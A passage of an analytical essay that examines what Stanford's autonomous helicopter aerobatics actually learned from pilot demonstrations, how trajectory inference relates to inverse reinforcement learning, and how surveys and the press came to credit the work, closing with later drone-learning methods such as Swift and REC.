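| 2010 chaos | Both: demonstrated flips, plus a chosen rate of spin | Probably pilot, with the spin removed by hand | Probably hand |

People wrote the equations of every model, so the model column refers only to the coefficients, which always came from flight data. The targets were based partly on demonstrations only from 2008 on. As far as the published accounts show, no controller in the table flew with weights chosen by an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm.

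### Is a target trajectory a reward?

Abbeel and colleagues presented their trajectory algorithm as a way of learning a reward function but also contrasted it with inverse reinforcement learning, and both descriptions are defensible.

The case for calling the target a reward is algebraic. For a single quantity s with target s* and penalty q, the reward is

−q(s − s*)² = −qs² + 2qs*s − qs*².

The last term is the same whatever the helicopter does, so it doesn't affect the controller. The rest is a weighted sum of two features, s² and s, with weights −q and 2qs*. If q is 1 and the target height is 10 meters, the weights are −1 and 20. Moving the target to 12 meters changes the second weight to 24. Inferring a target therefore amounts to inferring reward weights. The reward has the form Abbeel and Ng assumed in 2004, except that its weights change from moment to moment.

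At 20 control steps per second, the first 40 seconds of an airshow have 800 steps. Each step has a target for each of twelve state variables and four controls, which makes 12,800 targets. By comparison, the researchers set only about two dozen penalties by hand.

The argument against calling this reward inference is that the algorithm gets those numbers without treating the pilot's behavior as a choice. Inverse reinforcement learning does treat behavior as a choice, so the 2004 algorithm repeatedly compares the pilot with other controllers. The trajectory algorithm estimates a hidden signal from several noisy recordings, without solving a control problem or evaluating what else the pilot could have flown. Listgarten and colleagues used a similar model to align protein measurements, where there is no goal to infer. Seen this way, the 2008 work is system identification (fitting a model to data)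 and optimal control, with a target that also comes from data.

The inferred trajectory isn't the pilot's true reward, but that would be a weak objection, since the 2004 algorithm isn't guaranteed to recover the true reward either.

In one respect, the trajectory algorithm comes closer to inferring a goal than the 2004 algorithm does. If a pilot drifts 2 meters in every flip, the 2004 algorithm matches the pilot's feature totals, so its helicopter would drift about as much. The trajectory algorithm can treat much of the drift as error and remove it from the target, particularly when the drift differs from flight to flight.

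The trajectory algorithm also estimates how much each recorded quantity varies around its intended value, which could have served as evidence about the penalties. A pilot who holds height to within 20 centimeters but lets speed vary widely may care more about height, or may just find height easier to hold in that maneuver. The group used these variances to estimate the trajectory and chose the penalties separately.

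The target path is part of a reward function, but the group estimated it without working out why the pilot preferred it. This difference matters in practice if the penalties, the aircraft or the task changes.

### How much the weights mattered

A fairly wide range of reward functions worked with inferred targets, which Abbeel and colleagues attributed to the targets being nearly flyable.

A small calculation shows why this explanation is plausible. Let h be the height error and r the rotation error, in comparable units. Suppose the target is impossible to fly, and the best the controller can do is to make the two errors add up to 1. Minimizing ah² + br² then gives

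h = b/(a + b) and r = a/(a + b).

With equal weights, both errors are 0.5. If the weight on height is nine times as large, the height error falls to 0.1 and the rotation error rises to 0.9, which would be a visibly different flip. If the target is nearly flyable, so that the errors have to add up to only 0.1, the same change in weights reduces the height error from 0.05 to 0.01, a change too small to notice. If the target is exactly flyable, both errors can be zero whatever the weights are.

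The finding is informal, however. Abbeel and colleagues don't list the reward functions they tried or report how flight accuracy varied among them.

For the tic-toc and the first airshow, the group started with weights it had already tuned by comparing the computer's flights with the pilot's. It also kept the 2006 penalty on rapid control changes. The wide range of acceptable weights was therefore found using a reward function whose form people had already corrected.

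This is good evidence that the later flights didn't require precise inference of the penalties. Inverse reinforcement learning, in the narrow sense of computing weights from behavior, contributed little to those flights beyond a way of thinking about manual tuning. But if the target trajectory also counts as part of the reward, then the group had learned the part that mattered most.

### Would the target work on another helicopter?

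A goal should still make sense when the machine changes. For example, the instruction to avoid collisions applies to both a sports car and a truck, even though they have to brake at different times.

A target trajectory is harder to transfer to another helicopter than a goal such as "fly a round loop in a vertical plane". A helicopter that passes the bottom of a loop with a 10-meter radius at 14 meters per second needs an upward acceleration of v²/r = 19.6 meters per second squared, or 2g. Holding the helicopter up takes another 1g, so the rotor has to produce three times the helicopter's weight. A helicopter that can produce only twice its weight can't follow that trajectory. A round loop is still a sensible goal for it, but at that speed the loop would need a radius of 20 meters.

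A controller could still be set to follow the impossible target, but the weights would again determine which errors it allowed. The inferred target makes the weights unimportant because it suits one particular aircraft, which also limits its use on others. It includes control inputs, and the same collective setting would produce a different thrust on another helicopter.

The group had two aircraft to try this on, the XCell Tempest and the Synergy N9. Their rotor blades were the same length, and their weights differed by about 5 percent. The Synergy's center of gravity was closer to its rotor and didn't shift as the fuel ran down, and its better-cooled engine could sustain more power. Abbeel and colleagues flew both autonomously but don't report using a target from one to fly the other. This might well have worked, since updating the model after a flight could correct for modest changes to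 the aircraft. But success with such similar machines would be little evidence that the same approach would work on a helicopter with much less thrust.

The engine-off landings provide a more direct test, although the helicopter stayed the same and only the pilot changed, from a person to a computer. The goal was still to land gently with enough rotor speed, but the group had to slow down the pilot's recorded flare to suit what the computer could sense. The researchers had to work out this change themselves because they couldn't get it from the trajectory.

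In the chaos maneuver, part of a target carried over to a new task. But the researchers decided to keep the rotor disk's motion from the pilot's flips and replace the rest. The algorithm could not identify which parts of a flip were essential.

### How much of the goal came from written advice

The researchers' advice to the trajectory algorithm, such as "stay in one place" and "keep the loop in a vertical plane," was closer to a goal that would apply to any helicopter able to attempt the maneuver.

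The advice covered only a small part of each target trajectory. For flips, rolls and tic-tocs, it covered the three position coordinates among the sixteen numbers for each moment. For a loop, it covered position in one direction. The orientation, speeds, rotation rates, timing and controls had to come from the recordings and the dynamics model.

The recordings are least reliable for position, which is also what the group's main accuracy figures measure, so a few words of advice could have had a large effect on the published results. Coates and colleagues wrote that this kind of prior knowledge can greatly enhance the inferred trajectory, but they didn't report flights using a target inferred without it.

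Advice alone can't explain the improvement over the 2006 flips and rolls, because the hand-written targets for those maneuvers already kept the helicopter at a fixed point, which is a stricter form of the same advice. The later targets added a flyable motion around that point.

Abbeel and colleagues describe advice for the flips, rolls, tic-tocs and first airshow, but mention none specifically for the second airshow, which also included a split-S and a hurricane. If they used none there, the algorithm could produce good targets for these maneuvers from demonstrations alone, but they may have used some without describing it.

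### Too many changes between 2006 and 2008

Coates and colleagues compared their 2008 flips and rolls with those of 2006, and Abbeel and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2010. They named two differences between the methods, the target and the model. There were several others:

| | 2006 rolls | 2008 rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Hand-written | Inferred from demonstrations |
| Dynamics model | One for the whole maneuver | A local model for each moment |
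| Pilot | Ben Tse | Garett Oku |
| Controller | Computed before the flight | Recomputed in flight, two seconds ahead |
| Control rate | 10 commands per second | 20 commands per second |
| Position sensing | GPS cluster, later three cameras | Ground-based cameras |
| Helicopter | XCell Tempest | XCell Tempest |

The change of pilot probably mattered least for the 2006 rolls, because the 2006 pilot supplied control sweeps and a standard for tuning but no target trajectory. The control rate could have mattered more. A helicopter that rolls once a second turns 36 degrees between commands at 10 Hz and 18 degrees at 20 Hz.

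In the group's calm-air test of the second airshow, recomputing the controller in flight significantly lowered the cost. Part of the improvement in the rolls could therefore have come from recomputation.

That test also showed that recomputation wasn't essential for a tic-toc in calm air, since the helicopter repeatedly completed the second airshow without it, and that airshow included two kinds of tic-toc. The hand-written tic-tocs had failed with the 2006 controller, so the later success could have come from the new controller, the new target or the local models. Given the test, the new target and the local models are the most likely reasons, but their effects can't be separated.

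### Clues from the other maneuvers

One comparison largely isolates the effect of improving the models. Refining the first airshow changed the local models but kept the same target trajectory. Unless the weather or chance helped, better model data alone nearly halved the position error. The comparison doesn't show how much worse the baseline model would have been, because the models were local both before and after the change.

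The helicopter flew its 2006 funnels without an inferred target or local models, yet Abbeel and colleagues judged them more accurate than an expert pilot's. A funnel is a steady circle, so it is easy to specify, and the air around the helicopter changes little from moment to moment. This suggests that the two later methods, inferring targets and fitting local models, are most useful when a maneuver changes quickly.

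One good demonstration of the flare and a model that included rotor speed were enough for the engine-off landings, which Abbeel, Coates and colleagues first reported in *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* (2008). The pilot could probably repeat a flare more consistently than a long series of flips, so combining flights would have helped less.

Chaos is a reminder that learning wasn't always the obstacle, since the group solved it by changing the controller.

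### The missing experiment

To separate the target's contribution from the model's, the group would have needed to fly the same maneuver with all four combinations. For the rolls, the published position spreads fill two cells of the table:

| | Baseline model | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written target | 4.6 meters | Unknown |
| Inferred target | Unknown | 2.3 meters |

If the inferred target gave 2.5 meters with the baseline model, and the hand-written target gave 4.4 with local models, the inferred target would account for nearly all the improvement. If the figures were reversed, the local models would. If both were 4.4, only the combination would work, and it would make no sense to assign each part a percentage.

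Even the 4.6-meter cell would need new flights, because the old ones used the 2006 controller. The four combinations should share a helicopter, sensors, control rate and planning horizon. The reward weights are harder to keep equal, because weights that suit the inferred target might work poorly for the hand-written one, which is more sensitive to them. A fair test would allow each combination the same amount of tuning.

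The spread of the helicopter's position, the evenness of its rotation and the number of completed attempts would be better measures than its distance from the target. Distance would be misleading because the targets differ and one is impossible to fly.

Using local models with a hand-written target raises a technical problem, because the models depend on aligning the pilot's flights with the target. Dynamic time warping could use the roll angle to align the flights with a hand-written roll, but the models would then describe the air along the pilot's path while the controller tried to fly a different one. Adding data from the computer's own attempts might help, provided the first attempts were safe.

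The inferred target also depends on local modeling, because the trajectory algorithm corrects the baseline model's predicted accelerations at each moment. A controller that used the uncorrected model would treat a path the real helicopter can fly as impossible. In the first airshow, where the baseline model underestimated the rotor's pull, this controller would tend to apply too much collective. Local models would therefore probably matter more in the airshow than in gentler maneuvers.

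The pilot's single best flight would be worth adding as a third target. An inferred target is flyable and combines several demonstrations, so comparing it only with a hand-written target that is impossible to fly can't show which property helped. Comparing it with the best flight would show how much combining demonstrations added.

Testing six combinations on rolls, at 35 seconds each, would have taken three and a half minutes and less than half a tank of fuel. The researchers could have flown them in random order on several days to average out the wind. But they were trying to make the helicopter fly new maneuvers and had little need to fly combinations they expected to be worse.

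### What the public flight logs can show

Stanford's project page links to a set of flight logs alongside the 2010 paper. Garett Oku flew all the flights by hand on 6 August 2008. The logs contain his control inputs, the raw sensor readings, and two estimates of the helicopter's state, one from the filter used in flight and one from a smoother applied afterwards. The flights include flips, loops, tic-tocs, chaos, free fall, inverted vertical sweeps and aggressive freestyle flying.

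Researchers could use the recorded flights to study the parts of the method that don't require a controller. They could fit a baseline model and local models to some of the tic-tocs, then compare their predictions on others. They could also run the trajectory algorithm with and without advice, the drift term or the dynamics model, and measure how much the inferred path changes. Finally, they could check whether different sets of demonstrations lead to the same path. If they don't, the algorithm is probably reproducing quirks of particular flights instead of finding a path the pilot consistently intended.

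These tests need several demonstrations of the same maneuver, but the group recorded the logs to cover a wide range of helicopter dynamics rather than to repeat one routine ten times. Splitting a continuous series of flips or tic-tocs would provide more examples, but neighboring pieces share the same wind and much of the same drift, so they aren't independent demonstrations.

The logs contain no autonomous flights, so nobody can use them to recheck the comparison between 2006 and 2008 or the improvement in the first airshow. They also come from the Synergy N9, while Coates and colleagues flew their 2008 experiments on the XCell Tempest.

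Researchers could fill part of the gap by fitting a simulator to the logs and flying every combination of target and model in it. But if the simulator used the same local models as one of the controllers, that controller would have an unfair advantage. A different kind of model, such as Punjani and Abbeel's neural network, would be a fairer simulator. Its predictions would still be uncertain wherever a controller flew differently from Oku, as a poor controller probably would.

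## How the helicopters came to stand for apprenticeship learning

Few people who wrote about the helicopters tried to distinguish the contribution of the target trajectories from those of the models and the reward weights. Journalists described a machine that had taught itself, and researchers tended to credit the part closest to their own field.

### Helicopters that "taught themselves"

Stanford publicized the airshows in *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (September 2008). The university called a five-minute flight at the edge of campus an important demonstration of apprenticeship learning, in which robots learn by observing an expert instead of following instructions engineers write from scratch. The announcement doesn't mention reward functions or inverse reinforcement learning.

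The announcement explains why the group turned to a pilot. The researchers had no formal specification of flying well, which made even defining their goal difficult, so they defined it as whatever an expert pilot does at an airshow. The announcement also describes a failed attempt to write the tic-toc maneuver by hand, and explains that the algorithm worked out the ideal trajectory from flights that varied slightly.

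"Watching" was a loose description, since the computer worked from recorded flight data. "Teaching themselves" leaves out the people who wrote the equations, chose the better flights, supplied advice and set the reward weights.

Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* simplified the story further. The reporter wrote that the robot learned by observing an expert "rather than using software to control flight", although software controlled every autonomous flight. The article left out the search for an ideal trajectory, the new part of the method.

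Eric Feron had worked on MIT's aerobatic helicopter, the main precedent, and knew how hard the problem was, so his praise means more than the headlines. He told Stanford that its range of maneuvers was by far the largest in the field, and that the technology behind them impressed him more. But he too described the helicopter as teaching itself by watching a pilot.

### An award for the 2008 paper

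Machine-learning researchers had already honored the work by then. Coates presented the 2008 paper that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Helsinki, and Abbeel's publication list marks it as the conference's best application paper. The conference recording *Award Paper Joint Session* (2008) includes Coates's talk, which supports the claim of an award, but it doesn't give the category.

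In their abstract, Coates and colleagues describe an algorithm that extracts a desired trajectory and learns a local model for following it. They don't claim to have inferred a reward. Descriptions of the helicopters as a success of inverse reinforcement learning became prominent the following year.

### An introduction by a founder of inverse reinforcement learning

In July 2009, the group published an overview of its helicopter work in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Stuart Russell and Lawrence Saul wrote the one-page introduction that preceded it, *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, according to the magazine's 2009 table of contents.

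Russell and Saul begin with an older way of learning to fly from a pilot, in which researchers recorded the control movement a pilot made in each state and trained a program to make the same choice. The resulting controllers failed as soon as a disturbance took the aircraft into a state missing from the recordings. Russell and Saul suggest this is unsurprising, because such a controller contains no information about how the aircraft works or what the pilot is trying to do.

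The Stanford method learns a dynamics model, which describes how the aircraft works, and a reward function, which describes what the pilot wants. Learning these two often takes less experience than learning the right action for every state. Russell and Saul also explain that the group couldn't rely on trial and error alone because a beginner would crash too often and the researchers didn't know the reward function.

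They call the task of learning that reward "inverse reinforcement learning". They say the reward specifies both the desirable trajectories and the penalties for departing from them, and that the pilot's behavior and its variability contain information about both. This broad description fits the trajectories well but not the penalties, which the researchers set by hand, as they explained in a later article.

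Russell and Saul also write that the group solved a problem that had resisted traditional control theory for many years. The flights were new, but the controller extended a standard tool of control theory.

Russell and Saul were well qualified to judge the work, but Russell was also close to it through his own research, which may help explain the emphasis. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit him with introducing the subject in 1998, and he and Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. He also co-chaired the section of the magazine that carried the article, and Saul sat on its board.

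The Stanford researchers wrote that other robots did not yet routinely achieve comparable success on difficult tasks, and they called apprenticeship learning a plausible template for making progress on them.

### What surveys and courses remember

Arora and Doshi most clearly present the helicopter work as inverse reinforcement learning, calling helicopter flight an early and well-known application that brought the subject significant attention. They say inverse reinforcement learning recovered an expert's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, and researchers used the resulting reward function to teach the helicopter advanced maneuvers. They cite the 2006 paper on flips, rolls and funnels.

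In fact, people had set those weights by hand, although a reader of the 2006 paper's conclusion could easily think otherwise. Arora and Doshi also cite the group's 2009 article, which describes the manual procedure, but they cite it to show that some reward functions require a delicate balance between conflicting aims.

The helicopters are also a valuable example for their field. Arora and Doshi write that existing methods don't scale reasonably beyond a few dozen states or ten actions, which limits most demonstrations to toy problems. A real helicopter, with twelve continuous state variables, looks like an exception. The linear quadratic regulator avoids the usual limit on the number of states because it doesn't list them.

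*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) places the helicopters under model-based behavioral cloning, which uses a dynamics model to reproduce an expert's behavior without first inferring a reward. In a comparison of ways to represent a movement, the survey groups the 2010 paper with methods that use waypoints, a series of states to pass through in order. Abbeel co-wrote the survey, so this narrower reading has support from within the group.

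An encyclopedia entry on reinforcement learning for helicopters credits the aerobatics to apprenticeship learning and cites the 2004 inverse reinforcement learning paper there, although that paper reports no helicopter flights. The entry later distinguishes inferring a trajectory from choosing reward weights, and describes inverse reinforcement learning as a guide to choosing the weights. Gupta's 2024 course slides instead use the helicopter to illustrate how a linear quadratic regulator follows a path.

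Two of these five accounts, by Russell and Saul and by Arora and Doshi, present the helicopters as a success of inverse reinforcement learning. Of the other three, one treats them as an example of behavioral cloning, one divides the credit, and one uses them to teach control. Five accounts are too few to measure opinion across the field, but they show that no single interpretation is universally accepted.

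The 2010 paper also appears in the references of *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), *Imitation Learning* (2021), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The first and last also cite the 2004 paper. These references show that researchers on several subjects still consider the helicopters relevant, but not which part of the method each author credits, because the 2010 paper could be cited for almost any part.

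### Why this became the standard example

The flights were spectacular and took place on a real machine, and there is good evidence that this mattered. Feron praised the range of maneuvers, the 2008 award was for an application, and Russell and Saul advised readers to watch the videos before reading the article. Viewers who know no mathematics can see that a helicopter is flipping in place without crashing, but would find it harder to appreciate an improvement in driving on a simulated highway.

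The task also suited the argument for learning from people. Oku could fly a tic-toc, but the researchers had repeatedly failed to write down a trajectory for one. Stanford's announcement and Russell and Saul's introduction both made this point at the time. Many other tasks are also easier to demonstrate than to specify, including ordinary driving, which the 2004 paper used, but in the helicopter work, attempts to specify the maneuver by hand had visibly failed.

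Stanford also announced that the helicopter flew the routine better and more consistently than its teacher, Oku, and Russell and Saul repeated that it outperformed him. The claim answered a natural objection to learning from demonstrations, that a student who copies a teacher can't do better than the teacher. There is good evidence only that the helicopter flew more consistently.

The 2004 algorithm was designed only to match the expert, which is a reason not to credit it with the helicopters' reputation for surpassing their teacher. People who cite the helicopters as proof that inverse reinforcement learning can surpass a teacher are crediting it with a result of the 2008 trajectory algorithm.

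The shared name probably encouraged this confusion. "Apprenticeship learning" appears in the titles of the 2004 algorithm paper, Abbeel's dissertation and the 2010 helicopter paper. The 2004 title added "via inverse reinforcement learning", while Stanford's announcement used the term to mean learning by observing an expert. The confusion appears in at least one survey, but it is conjecture that the name caused it, and the conclusion of the 2006 paper could have caused the same confusion under any name.

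Ng and Abbeel later became two of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence. Their fame may have helped keep the example well known, though it came too late to explain the award of 2008 or the introduction of 2009. Ng used the helicopter to teach reinforcement learning at Stanford, and Abbeel taught the control methods at Berkeley, so many students learned about the work directly from them. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affected the work's reputation.

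The best-supported explanation for the early attention is therefore that the flights were dramatic and that people could demonstrate the task but not specify it. The name and the researchers' prominence may explain why the example lasted, and why it became more closely tied to inverse reinforcement learning than the flights justify. A study of how later papers cite the work could test this by checking whether those that cite the 2004 and 2010 papers together are more likely to describe the reward weights as learned.

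### The method on other robots

The group used apprenticeship learning on several machines, and one of its other projects fits the account in surveys better than the helicopters do. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (2008), Abbeel, Dmitri Dolgov, Ng and Sebastian Thrun addressed planners that have to weigh many objectives against each other. Engineers usually set the weights by hand, but demonstrating a few good trajectories is often easier. Their algorithm inferred suitable trade-offs from such demonstrations, automating a step that people still performed for the helicopter. Poor weights are also less likely to destroy the machine in this task.

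In 2010, van den Berg and colleagues, including Abbeel, applied the idea of combining demonstrations to surgical robots. They guided a robot's arms through a task, such as tying a surgical knot, several times and extracted a smooth reference trajectory. The robot then repeated the task at gradually increasing speeds, and after each attempt they adjusted its controls to correct for its errors.

A robot that can trace a path correctly may still be unable to trace it faster. Halving the time doubles every velocity and quadruples every acceleration, and the motors may not be able to produce those accelerations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* cites the 2010 work for this difficulty and compares it to the correspondence problem, in which a demonstrator and a robot have different bodies.

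Other researchers developed the representation of the trajectory. The helicopter algorithm ends with a single target and leaves the variation between flights out of it. Probabilistic movement primitives, which Paraschos and colleagues introduced in 2013, keep that variation. They describe a movement as

x(t) = Ψ(t)ᵀω + noise,

where Ψ(t) is a fixed set of curves and ω contains the weight of each curve. Every demonstration gives a different ω, and together the demonstrations give an average and a measure of how the weights vary together.

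This allows a robot to adjust a movement. Suppose the demonstrations that end higher also tend to pass higher through the middle. If someone asks for a higher end point, the calculation raises the middle of the path too. But the basic calculation requires demonstrations that are already lined up in time, whereas the helicopter algorithm had to compute that alignment. It also has no dynamics model to check that the new path is flyable, and it doesn't guarantee stability.

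Guided cost learning, a later method of inverse reinforcement learning, uses local models much as the group did. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the method runs the current controller, fits local linear dynamics to the resulting trajectories, updates the controller, and repeats. This resembles the helicopter's refinement between test flights, but guided cost learning also learns the reward. The resemblance alone doesn't show that one method came from the other.

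### Agile flight without a pilot's demonstrations

Drones have since reached expert level in racing without human demonstrations. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Kaufmann and colleagues reported that their drone, Swift, had beaten three champion human pilots in head-to-head races. Swift learned by trial and error in a simulator, which the researchers corrected with data from real flights. They wrote its reward by hand, mainly to encourage progress toward the next gate.

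Simulation removes one of the two obstacles that Russell and Saul described, since a simulated drone can crash thousands of times without damaging a real one. Racing largely avoids the other, because its goal of passing the gates as fast as possible is easy to specify. In aerobatics, it is still hard to specify what counts as good flying.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, addressed this by asking for comparisons between flights. They report that most reinforcement learning methods for quadrotors rely on hand-written rewards. For aerobatics, they found that such rewards agreed with human judgment only 60.7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance.

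Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), works as follows:

1. Fly many trajectories in a simulator, and show them in pairs to a judge.
2. Train several neural networks to assign rewards that predict the judge's choices.
3. Use reinforcement learning to improve the controller under those rewards.
4. Collect new comparisons from the improved controller's flights, retrain the networks, and continue.

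The networks' disagreement shows how uncertain the reward is. If the predicted total rewards of two flights have averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the probability that the judge prefers the first flight is

Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Suppose the first flight's average is 2 points higher. If both standard deviations are 1, the predicted probability is 92 percent, but if both are 3, it falls to 68 percent. The usual formula uses only the difference in reward, and gives 88 percent in both cases.

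The controller also receives a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, so it tries maneuvers that would be useful to have judged. A third of the pairs shown to the judge are also ones the networks disagree on. Before each retraining, the researchers reset the network that predicted the latest choices worst, partly to keep them all from converging on the same answer.

The resulting controllers flew a real 220-gram quadrotor through continuous powerloops (a form of vertical loop) and a vertical figure eight without further training. Nobody had to demonstrate either maneuver, and someone who can't fly can still judge which of two flights looks better.

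The sources of information have changed considerably since the Stanford flights:

| | Human demonstrations | Source of the goal | How the controller was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford airshows, 2008 | Several flights of each routine | Inferred trajectory, advice and hand-set penalties | Computed from a model fitted to real flights |
| Swift, 2023 | None | Hand-written reward | Trained in a corrected simulator |
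| REC, 2025 | None | Comparisons between flights | Trained in a simulator |

Both drones were quadrotors, which are simpler than helicopters, so their success doesn't show that the Stanford group could have done without the pilot's recordings in 2008.

REC resembles the group's manual tuning of 2006 more than the trajectories the group inferred. In both REC and manual tuning, people look at flights, notice what is wrong, and change the reward. Merk and colleagues replace the researcher's choice of weight with many simple comparisons, and do not need a pilot's flight as the standard.

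With REC, the quadrotor reached 88.4 percent of the score of a controller trained directly on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2 percent for an earlier preference method. For these main performance figures, the researchers used a synthetic judge that selected whichever flight scored higher on the hand-written reward. The figures therefore measure how well REC recovers a reward someone has already written, but not how much people would like the flying, since people often disagreed with such rewards.
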